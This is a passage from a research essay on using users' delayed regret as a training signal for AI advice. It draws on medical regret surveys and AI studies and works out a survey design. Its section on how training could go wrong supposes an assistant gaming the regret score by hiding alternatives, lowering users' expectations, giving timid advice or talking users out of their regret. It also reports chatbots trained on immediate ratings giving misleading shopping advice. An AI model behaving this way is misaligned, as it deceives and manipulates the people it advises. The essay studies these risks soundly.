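Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people in the United States to use either a version of Llama-3-8B trained on immediate ratings or one trained on hindsight ratings. Ten people tried each version in each of ten shopping scenarios.

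Participants received a requirement, asked about features or prices, and decided whether to buy. They then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, while people who had bought nothing learned nothing new. Everyone then rated their satisfaction again, and buyers chose to keep the product or return it. The researchers counted a return as regret.

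| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |

A developer who looked only at the immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot, because the gap of 0.05 is about a third of its standard error and could easily be due to chance. The gap of 1.06 in the hindsight ratings is more than five times its standard error.

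Among people who used the hindsight-trained chatbot, those who gave higher immediate ratings also tended to have made better purchases. The researchers found no such relationship among users of the other chatbot. One explanation is that people can judge advice reasonably well on the spot when it is accurate, but training a chatbot on those immediate judgments produces advice that they can no longer judge.

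The sample is smaller than it looks, because the researchers generated the chatbots' replies in advance for only ten scenarios. A different ten might have given somewhat different figures, although the hindsight-trained version did consistently better across the ten they used.

The researchers also checked whether their simulated customers behaved like real ones. For each of another ten scenarios, they asked 30 people which of two shops they preferred. The language model's choice matched the majority's in all ten, and its purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time. The ten matches are encouraging but weak evidence, because a model that matched the majority only 74% of the time would still match all ten about once in 20 attempts. Comparing the model with the majority also hides disagreement between individuals, which matters most in a preference-sensitive decision.

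### How shopping differs from a medical choice

Conditions in the shopping study were nearly ideal for hindsight ratings. The researchers assigned each participant a requirement, so nobody had to work out what they wanted. Our prostate patient, however, has to decide how much continence matters to him compared with a lower risk of the cancer spreading, and he may change his mind after living with the result.

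The outcome was also a plain fact that didn't depend on luck. If a chatbot describes a television as 8K and it isn't, the advice was wrong. But a patient who has a rare complication after surgery could rate the advice poorly in hindsight, even though it may have been excellent. Simulation partly solves this problem, because a developer can run the same choice a thousand times and average the ratings. But the simulation would need data on how often complications occur and how people feel about them years later. Medical researchers run regret surveys largely because they don't know how people will feel.

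Half of the participants finished the study in less than five minutes, so they had little time to forget what the chatbot had told them or to change their standards. They were also spending imaginary money and could return the product for free. Patients cannot undo an operation, and some may come to approve of theirs partly for that reason.

The fall in regret from 0.64 to 0.23 is therefore good evidence that hindsight ratings can penalise false claims about checkable facts. It is much weaker evidence about advice on whether to change jobs or leave a partner, where the user may never find out whether the advice was right.

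### Regret in real conversations with Claude

Some users of AI assistants report their regret without being asked. Sharma and colleagues looked for such reports in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from about a week in December 2025. A quick screening model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then graded the rest for their potential to distort the user's beliefs, moral judgments or actions. If that potential was at least moderate, the model also checked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user writing that they should have trusted their own instincts.

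The researchers found signs in about 270 conversations, or 0.018%, that users had acted against their own values. One group of these users had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that the assistant wrote, and later regretted it. Some of the messages led to arguments or rejection.

The small number of such reports and the way they were collected limit how useful they could be for training. Only about one conversation in 5,600 contained signs of this kind of harm. The true rate is probably higher, because the researchers could detect regret only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation. Medical surveys that rely on open questions also miss regret that respondents don't mention.

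Signs that users had adopted false beliefs were more common, at 0.048%, or about 720 conversations. Some of these users believed in elaborate conspiracies against them and had ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or lost money as a result. Most still held their beliefs and expressed no regret.

In the separate sample of conversations that users had rated, the thumbs-up rate was low where users regretted their actions but above average where they showed signs of having adopted false beliefs. The low rate is unsurprising, because the researchers often identified regretted actions from users' complaints.

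The high approval among people with false beliefs is more informative, and it fits the December conversations, in which most such users kept their beliefs even though some had acted on them and suffered for it. Hindsight ratings from these users could reward the assistant for misleading them. Liang and colleagues avoided this problem by telling every buyer the truth about the product, but nobody can reliably do the same for a man who wrongly believes his colleagues are spying on him. Regret scores in medicine have the same weakness, since a patient who never discovers that she misunderstood a risk has no reason to regret her choice.

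### Asking users again after days or months

Researchers have also followed up with users after the conversation ended, but they have mostly not asked how the advice turned out. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), in which people reported following an AI's advice about health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. According to Sharma and colleagues, the experiment found no discernible long-term benefit to their well-being. Well-being matters, but a person's general mood could easily stay the same after one very good or very bad piece of advice.

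Akbulut and colleagues came closer to measuring decision regret. They asked 992 people to talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. For some participants, the chatbot tailored its replies using summaries of earlier sessions or answers to a questionnaire. On the last day, participants rated three statements that closely match items in the Decision Regret Scale (DRS): that the decision was right, that they regretted it and that they would do the same again.

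Participants rated their regret about sharing personal information with the chatbot, not about following its advice. Compared with no tailoring, regret on a seven-point scale was 0.14 points higher when the chatbot used questionnaire answers and 0.08 points higher when it used summaries. Both differences could be due to chance. It would have been too early to ask about the advice anyway, because participants answered the survey straight after the last session, which they spent planning a difficult conversation with someone.

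Over the five days, participants rated the chatbot as increasingly competent and useful and became more willing to act on its advice, whether or not it tailored its replies. They gave each rating immediately, and the ratings rose even though no one checked whether the advice had worked. A developer who asks for a second rating a week later could therefore mistake the effect of familiarity for evidence of good results.

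People can also think highly of advice that doesn't change what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided about a donation after talking to an AI, talking to another person or receiving no advice. Participants judged the AI advisers more trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, but also more sycophantic. Donations did not differ between the three groups. If someone would have made the same decision without the advice, their later regret is weak evidence about the adviser.

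A comparison group is the best protection against giving an assistant credit or blame for what would have happened anyway. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) randomly assigned 254 adults either to one session with a chatbot designed to challenge painful beliefs about a breakup or to surveys alone. The table shows how far average scores on a breakup distress questionnaire had fallen.

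| Time of asking | Chatbot | Surveys only |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 9.2 points | 3.7 points |
| About 36 days | 9.8 points | 7.3 points |

At seven days the chatbot seemed to have a fairly large effect, of 0.70 standard deviations. By about 36 days the effect had fallen to 0.26, mostly because the people without a chatbot had largely caught up. After a month, they had improved about three-quarters as much as the chatbot group. A user who is asked whether the chatbot helped cannot see this comparison, and might credit the chatbot with her whole recovery.

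The trial measured distress rather than opinions of the advice, and participants knew whether they had used the chatbot. A third of them were lost within a week, even though the researchers had recruited them through a paid survey service. Losses were similar in both groups, which makes the comparison more reliable, but they show how hard it is to reach users again.

Longer studies lose more participants. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and reached only 439 of them about a year later. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using the service. A company that surveyed only its current customers would have missed those 108, and people who leave may well be less satisfied.

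The study also gives a reason not to treat continued use as approval. People who used the service more intensively at the start were more likely to be using it a year later, but sustained use was associated with slightly lower well-being. The chatbots may not have caused the lower well-being, because people whose lives had become harder may have turned to them more.

### Delayed signals in AI training today

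Published accounts of commercial assistants mostly describe immediate feedback. Liang and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, companies trained shopping chatbots such as Amazon's Rufus on the satisfaction users expressed immediately. Sharma and colleagues note that Anthropic keeps rated Claude conversations longer than ordinary ones. Longer retention would make it easier to match a late judgment to the original advice, but users usually give these ratings early. Companies publish little about their training data, so some may already use later judgments.

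Advertisers have more experience with delayed outcomes. *DMRL* (2026), a paper on advertising and recommendation systems, describes methods for training models on purchases that may happen long after someone clicks an ad. The main danger is counting people who haven't bought anything yet as people who never will.

Regret would raise the same problem. Suppose 10% of users will eventually regret some advice, but only 30% of those do so within a week. A one-week survey would find regret in 3% of users and wrongly count as content the 7% who regret the advice later. If the developer knows from earlier users that 30% of regret appears by then, dividing 3% by 0.30 gives the true rate of 10%. This corrects the total but does not identify which users will later regret the advice. The method also suits purchases better than regret, because shops record purchases automatically, while regret usually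 goes unrecorded unless somebody asks about it.

Other researchers use the user's next message as feedback. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a model scores the assistant's attempt as 100, 80, 20 or 0, but only if the user's reaction is a clear verdict on the result. Silence, sarcasm and thanks for the effort don't count. On the DRS, by contrast, each neutral answer adds 10 points to a patient's regret score. Leaving out unclear reactions avoids mistaking silence for approval, but it gives blunt users more influence. The reaction also comes too soon to reflect most consequences outside the chat.

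In *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026), an assistant writes several drafts and learns to predict how the user would respond to each. The user sees only one draft, so after the exchange ends, the researchers ask a simulated user how it would have replied to the others. Patients can't provide comparable information about treatments they didn't have. But the simulated replies are reactions to the drafts' wording, not to their consequences, and are only as realistic as the simulated user.

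When everyone agrees on what counts as success, developers can train on the outcome itself, without anyone's judgment. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) built a simulated food wholesaler that an AI agent supplies for 90 days. If the agent fails to fill a restaurant's order, the restaurant buys less over the following weeks. Success is the change in the value of the business, and the researchers can restart the simulation from any morning to see what a different decision would have done.

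AI agents often failed to connect a decision with its delayed effects. Some effects were hard to see because the sales records omitted walk-in shoppers who found the shelves empty. Only three of 16 leading models made more money than a simple fixed buying rule. The researchers examined 323 simulated quarters in which unfilled orders drove customers away. In 21% of them, the agent, in its notes or reasoning, linked falling orders to its own earlier shortfalls. In 4%, the agent also protected all its customers from further shortfalls within three days of making that link.

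Bansal and colleagues then trained an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, by having it continue from points in other models' recorded runs, and tested it on a business it had not seen in training. The trained model reversed its customer protections once per quarter on average, compared with 5.8 times before training, and the share of quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from 25% to 8%. Average profit rose by $1,489, but the standard error was $1,133, so the increase could be due to chance. The model still kept too little stock early in the quarter and had to pay for expensive emergency supplies.

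## How a regret measure for AI advice could be built from the medical lessons

Suppose a woman in Leeds asks an AI assistant whether to accept a job in London. It pays £12,000 a year more, but her rent would rise by £9,000, her partner would have to move too, and her mother, who lives nearby, is in poor health. Work and careers made up 26% of the conversations in which users sought personal guidance, according to Anthropic figures quoted in the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice. Is that prudent?*

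The best choice depends on the user's preferences, so the developer has no correct answer to grade the assistant's advice against. The developer could instead ask her later whether she regrets what she did. Medical evidence is relevant to nearly every step in designing such a survey, but AI researchers have tested only a few of those steps.

### Naming the decision

She has decided to consult the assistant, to tell it about her mother, to follow or ignore its advice, and to take or refuse the job. The developer should ask about the last decision and name it in the question. The Decision Regret Scale (DRS) suits discrete decisions, and in the appendicitis trial a loosely worded question may have led some patients to rate their decision to join the trial. The survey should also go to people who refused a job, because bad advice can lead someone to refuse a job as easily as to take one. Some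 users will have lost the offer or still be undecided, so the form has to begin by asking what happened.

AI researchers have used regret questions. Akbulut and colleagues asked people whether they regretted sharing information with a chatbot. *Would I regret being different?* (2025) used all five DRS statements, but participants answered as if they were the employee in a story about AI use at work. Neither study asked about a real decision that someone had made on an AI's advice.

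### Separating the assistant's part from the user's

If a regret measure asks users whether they regret relying on an AI assistant, their answers might depend on what they think of AI. In *Guidance Source Matters* (2025), people working on a data analysis task rated how much they regretted relying on the guidance they received, from 1 (none at all) to 7 (a lot). The median was 5.0 for guidance attributed to AI and 2.0 for guidance attributed to an expert or a group of analysts. With no source given, it was 3.5.

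Asking whether the advice helped is no better. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, either about a health, career or relationship problem or about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 76% of the first group and 60% of the hobby group said they had followed the advice they were given. People who had followed it rated its effect on their feelings about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who had not, and this gap was the same in both groups. Without the hobby group, the researchers might have credited the personal advice with a benefit that talking about hobbies also seemed to bring.

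A better method is for the developer to randomly assign users with job offers to one of two versions of the assistant, then ask everyone about the job without mentioning the assistant. Other influences on regret, such as a bad landlord or a gloomy temperament, will affect both groups about equally, so a clear difference in average regret can be attributed to the versions. The appendicitis trial worked this way, and AI researchers already routinely randomise people between chatbots. A third group given no advice would show whether either version helps.

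The comparison must include users who ignored the advice. The two versions may persuade different kinds of people, so dropping everyone who wasn't persuaded could leave groups that already differed before they got the advice. Randomising can't show how far the assistant influenced this particular woman, who might have moved to London anyway.

### Choosing the questions

The five DRS statements are a sensible core, and keeping their wording would make the results comparable with results from medicine. The developer should report the statement about harm separately, since the Dutch prostate trial linked it to the outcome rather than the choice. If the woman's new manager is a bully, she may agree that moving did her a lot of harm and still think it was a reasonable choice.

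An open question should follow, because AI may cause kinds of regret that the medical scale doesn't cover. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) studied students who gave tasks to an AI agent, a system that can act on a user's behalf. Some rated the result a success but regretted, or felt uneasy, that the agent had acted without their authorisation. The researchers had not set out to measure this "delegation regret" but found it in the students' written comments. They had written their own rating questions because no existing questionnaire covered approval of individual actions. If an agent accepted the London job for the woman before she had made up her mind, she could be furious with the agent but still score close to zero on the DRS because she was happy with the job.

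### When to ask, and what to record beforehand

Someone who moves for work faces the drawbacks first, such as a deposit, an unfamiliar office and weekends without friends, while a promotion might take two years. Someone who stays is comfortable for the first few months, and any damage to their career appears later. A survey after one month would therefore favour an assistant that tells people to stay, much as an early survey favours radiotherapy over surgery. The developer should survey everyone at the same intervals after the decision, and at least twice.

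This timetable comes from medicine, but some evidence from AI research suggests that first impressions fade. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), chatbots designed to seek a relationship with the user improved people's mood by 2.5 percentage points more than chatbots designed to avoid one. The advantage shrank with repeated use, and psychosocial health had not improved after a month.

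| Time | What the developer collects |
|---|---|
| Before any advice | How much she cares about salary, career, her partner's work and time with her mother; which way she is leaning; how sure she is; her mood |
| Just after she decides | What she chose, whether she knows the main facts, and which alternatives she considered |
| 6 months after deciding | DRS, how life compares with her expectations, her mood, and an open question |
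| 18 months after deciding | The same again |

The early records matter because she may later misremember what she wanted or expected. The hospital patients in Brisbane misremembered their health ratings after only a few weeks.

Her values also need to be recorded before the assistant replies, since the conversation may change them. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a trial in which Soh and colleagues randomly assigned people to reflect on their careers either with a GPT-4o agent or in a written journal. Both groups spent ten days on the same exercises, such as choosing a goal and planning steps towards it. The researchers ran the trial with students and then with a national online sample, and people who had talked to the agent ended up less committed to their career plans. That could be a good result if the plans were weak, but it means that the assistant has partly shaped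 any answers given after such a conversation.

The form has to be short. Participants took a median of 26 minutes to complete Akbulut and colleagues' intake survey, but they were paid $20 an hour. Someone who only wants advice about a job might put up with five or six quick ratings.

### Turning the answers into a label

Suppose one version of the assistant truly lowers regret by an average of 5 points out of 100, which is the same as every user moving one answer by one step. Suppose also that scores vary as much as they did among Xu and colleagues' Chinese inpatients, whose standard deviation was 16.25. If the developer picks one user of each version at random, then

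chance that the user of the better version has less regret = Φ(5 / (16.25 × √2)) ≈ 59%

Here Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. A developer who used such pairs as training labels would mark the worse version as better about 41% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Improving the questionnaire would barely help. Based on the retest figures, about 29% of the variation in scores is measurement error. Removing all of it would reduce the standard deviation to 13.7 and raise the 59% only to 60%. Most of the variation comes from real differences between people, some of whom had better luck or a harder choice.

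Groups are a different matter. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs

users per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 16.25² / 5² ≈ 166

| Users of each version | Chance that the better version has the lower average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59% |
| 10 | 75% |
| 50 | 94% |
| 166 | 99.7% |

With 166 users of each version, this chance is well above 80% because merely getting the order right is easier than reaching statistical significance.

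These figures are approximate because regret scores rarely follow a bell curve. If 43% of each group scored zero, as in the Canadian family-practice sample, about 18% of pairs would tie at zero and give no label. Averages of 166 people are much less sensitive to the shape of the distribution, but the number of people needed still depends on the spread of scores, and rises to about 425 per group with the standard deviation of 26 found among bereaved Germans.

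The 166 people needed per group must all answer the follow-up, so the developer has to start with more. Luettgau and colleagues kept about 95% of their participants for two to three weeks, but Zhang and colleagues reached only 37% of theirs after about a year and had to use a statistical model to correct for dropout. At a 37% response rate, the developer would need to start with about 448 users per group. If the better version helps only people who follow its advice, the developer would need still more. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, 65% of those who discussed careers followed the advice. A 5-point benefit among 65% of users averages only 3.2 points across the group. Detecting that takes about 395 respondents per group, or about 1,065 users at the start if 37% respond.

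Recording how sure people are before they get advice would recover some of this. In the DRS's original validation, decisional conflict correlated with regret at 0.31 to 0.52. If uncertainty before the advice predicted later regret equally well, adjusting for it would cut the 166 to between 121 and 150.

Individual labels can still be useful for training if their errors are random, because a preference model learns from many thousands of comparisons and random errors should largely cancel out, as they do in a group average. But people with sick parents or failing marriages ask different questions from people choosing a laptop, and they probably have more regret whatever the answer. A model trained on their scores could learn to recognise unhappy topics instead of bad advice.

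Developers have run into this problem with simpler signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots already in public use, describes models trained to predict whether users would continue a conversation or give a thumbs-up. The proportion of positive ratings differed so much between uses, such as romantic role-play and making images, that a model could predict ratings from the type of use rather than the quality of the answer. Users also tended to give the thumbs-up to the final answer and not to a clarifying question that came before it, so the models scored long answers above questions. The most useful reply to the woman in Leeds might have been a question about how often she sees her mother.

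*CharacterFlywheel* calls these models unsuitable as a direct training target and uses them as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers. Delayed regret has the same weaknesses and is measured a year later. It is better suited to deciding which of two versions to release than to labelling the answer this woman received.

### How training on regret could go wrong

Even a score for a whole version of the assistant becomes a target if the developer repeatedly adjusts the assistant to lower it. The effects described below follow from how the scale works, but none has been shown in an AI system trained on real users' regret.

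The assistant could hide alternatives. The woman is unlikely to wish she had asked to work remotely from Leeds if nobody mentioned that option. For the same reason, hindsight ratings in Liang and colleagues' simulations did not penalise a chatbot for concealing a cheaper product.

The assistant could also lower her expectations. Prostate patients whose treatment went much worse than they had expected were far more likely to have regret. If the assistant described London as lonely and the job as dull, an ordinary year there would feel like a pleasant surprise. This might not work, since the appendicitis patients with the highest hopes for antibiotics had no more regret than the others. But if it lowered her regret, training would reinforce it.

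Timid advice is perhaps the most likely result, because the DRS can't go below zero. Suppose moving gives the woman a 70% chance of a life she loves (a score of 0) and a 30% chance of a miserable year (a score of 60). Her expected regret is 18. If staying would leave her mildly wistful (a score of 10), an assistant trained to minimise regret will tell her to stay. A wonderful outcome scores no better than an acceptable one, so the measure rewards avoiding disasters and gives almost no credit for taking a worthwhile risk. It would also favour advice to rent before buying or to ask for a six-month trial, which is often sensible but can rule out opportunities that are open only to people who commit.

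Finally, the assistant could talk her out of her regret, since she will probably still be using it when the survey arrives. If it answers every complaint about London by reminding her how carefully she chose, her regret score may fall without any improvement in her life or in the original advice. She may be grateful for the comfort and benefit from it, but her score would no longer be evidence about the advice.

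Some AI experiments make this last danger plausible. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral AI, or to none. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal problems, many involving something unwise they had done or were considering. The sycophantic AI changed how participants felt about interacting with other people, even though it was not directly advising them to change those feelings. It seems no harder for an assistant to change how someone feels about a job she discusses with it every week.

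Akbulut and colleagues' participants may have changed their standards for sharing information before they were asked how much they regretted sharing it. After five days of conversations, they found it more acceptable for people to share intimate information with AI, and this view had shifted more than their views on seeking advice, care or friendship from it. Every group talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show how much of the shift the conversations caused. But low regret at the end may partly reflect a new idea of what is normal to share.

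### Health systems that rewarded good scores

Medicine has already tried rewarding providers for what patients report. CMS, the agency that runs the Medicare insurance programme in the United States, surveys patients after they leave hospital. It began publishing hospitals' pain management scores in 2008 and using the survey scores to help set their payments in 2012, according to its *2017 Mode Patient Mix Adjustment Pain Composite Measure White Paper*. Critics, including the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA), feared that doctors would prescribe more opioids to please patients, according to ASA's *CMS Removes Pain Management Questions from HCAHPS Survey* (2016). CMS removed the pain scores from the payment formula starting with the 2018 financial year.

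Medicare dropped the pain questions from its patient survey without proof that they caused harm. Pain News Network's *Medicare Drops Pain Questions in Patient Survey* quotes the agency as admitting that there was "no empirical evidence of this effect". A 2017 study by Lee and colleagues of surgical patients in Michigan then found no correlation between hospitals' pain scores and how many opioids they prescribed after surgery, as both AJMC's *HCAHPS Pain Scores Not Associated With Opioid Prescribing After Surgery* and Michigan OPEN's *Postoperative Opioid Prescribing and the Pain Scores* report.

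That finding suggests hospitals couldn't raise their scores just by prescribing more opioids. It doesn't show whether the payments changed prescribing, because all the hospitals were under the same payment scheme, and a doctor who wrongly believed that opioids raise scores might still have prescribed more. Training an AI, by contrast, strengthens whatever actually raises the score, whether or not anyone has thought of it.

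The evidence for selective reporting is firmer. In *Changes in Patient Experiences and Assessment of Gaming Among Large Clinician Practices* (2021), Roberts, Song and colleagues examined a Medicare scheme that let practices choose which measures would count towards their pay. Practices were more likely to include patient-experience scores if theirs were already high. Requiring all large practices to publish their scores was not associated with better patient experiences. An AI company that could choose which regret surveys to publish would have a similar incentive to pick the favourable ones.

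Other schemes, which rewarded treatment or clinical results rather than patients' opinions, seem to have had similar side effects. *Incentivizing performance in health care*, a review of unintended consequences, describes providers who promoted the rewarded treatments over others, failed to obtain informed consent, or pressured patients who refused. These practices resemble an AI adviser hiding alternatives.

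An assistant trained to reduce users' regret might learn to be timid and send people with the hardest decisions elsewhere, much as surgeons may avoid high-risk patients when their results are published. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* cites a survey of heart surgeons in New York, where the state published results for bypass operations but not for emergency repairs of a torn aorta. In the survey, 66% said they would be less likely to accept a high-risk bypass patient than an equally risky patient with a torn aorta.

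*How Financial and Reputational Incentives Can Be Used to Improve Medical Care* (Roland and Dudley, 2015) concluded that such incentive schemes can improve care but also have substantial unintended consequences. None of these schemes paid anyone for low decision regret, so they are only indirect evidence about what would happen if a developer rewarded low regret.

### Where AI is easier to study than medicine, and where it is harder

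The developer's biggest advantage is the number of users it can recruit. A popular assistant could find 166 users with job offers almost immediately, while the 22 decision aid trials that measured regret averaged 168 participants each. Randomly assigning chatbot versions is also easier than randomly assigning surgery. In the appendicitis trial, 510 people declined to have their treatment chosen at random, but few users who had agreed to take part would object as strongly to receiving one of two reasonable chatbots.

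The developer also has a transcript, while most medical studies rely on the patient's memory of what her doctor said. Luettgau and colleagues used AI graders to count the suggestions in each conversation and rate how consequential and reversible the advice was. If one version produced less regret, a developer could check in the same way whether it had given better information or had just stopped mentioning risky options. This requires keeping conversations until the last survey, which conflicts with users' privacy. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, promised to delete participants' data once they had finished their analysis.

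Regret is harder to measure for AI advice than for medical treatment, partly because most people don't ask an assistant about anything as serious as cancer. Luettgau and colleagues describe their participants' problems as mostly low-stakes. Someone who asked which sofa to buy will probably report no regret or have forgotten the conversation, so a survey of all users would mix a few important decisions with thousands of trivial ones. A better survey would include only people who said beforehand that the decision mattered to them.

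It is also harder to tell what the chatbot's advice caused. A surgeon's operation plainly caused the scar, but the woman in Leeds also talked to her partner, her mother and perhaps a second chatbot. If all users have other advisers, the chatbot's versions will differ less in their effects, and the developer will need more users to detect a difference.

The most serious difference is that the user keeps talking to the adviser. A prostate patient may see his surgeon a few times in the year after his operation, while a user may talk to the same assistant every day before and after the survey. Akbulut and colleagues found that after five days of advice, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for personal advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. In two of the three groups, they had also become less comfortable asking people. The developer can send the survey separately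 from the chat and keep the assistant from discussing it, but it can't remove any influence that eighteen months of conversation has had on the user's answers.

### Checking the choice directly

The developer could instead measure informed values-choice congruence, as some of the decision aid trials did. Before giving advice, it would ask the woman how much each consideration matters to her. Just after she decides, it would test whether she knows the relevant facts, such as that the higher rent would use up her after-tax raise. If she knows them and rated time with her mother 9 out of 10 and salary 3, staying in Leeds is probably the congruent choice.

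This check has large practical advantages over regret. The result is available within days, before luck has played a part and before the assistant has had months to influence her. It may also need far fewer people. The medical trials found that decision aids raised the share of congruent choices from 295 to 481 per 1,000 and lowered regret by an estimated 1.23 points. If an AI adviser had exactly the same effects, and regret scores had a standard deviation of 16.25, the numbers needed for 80% power would be:

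| Measure | Users per group |
|---|---|
| Informed values-choice congruence | about 104 |
| Decision regret | about 2,740 |

Congruence has an advantage partly because it counts knowledge as well as fit, so the developer should report the two separately. The developer should also keep the assistant from coaching users on the test questions or helping them rate their values, since the assistant could then steer both the ratings and the choice towards the same option. Few if any AI developers seem to have tried this check on everyday advice, although patients in the knee replacement trial gave their preferences before their results were predicted.

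Measures of congruence and regret would detect different failures. If an assistant never mentioned remote work, its users might still report little regret, but a knowledge test that asked about the alternatives would reveal the omission. The woman could make a congruent choice using a list of considerations that left out her partner's job, and discover the gap only after he had been out of work in London for a year. The developer could then learn what to add to the list from her regret score or, more likely, from her answer to the open question.
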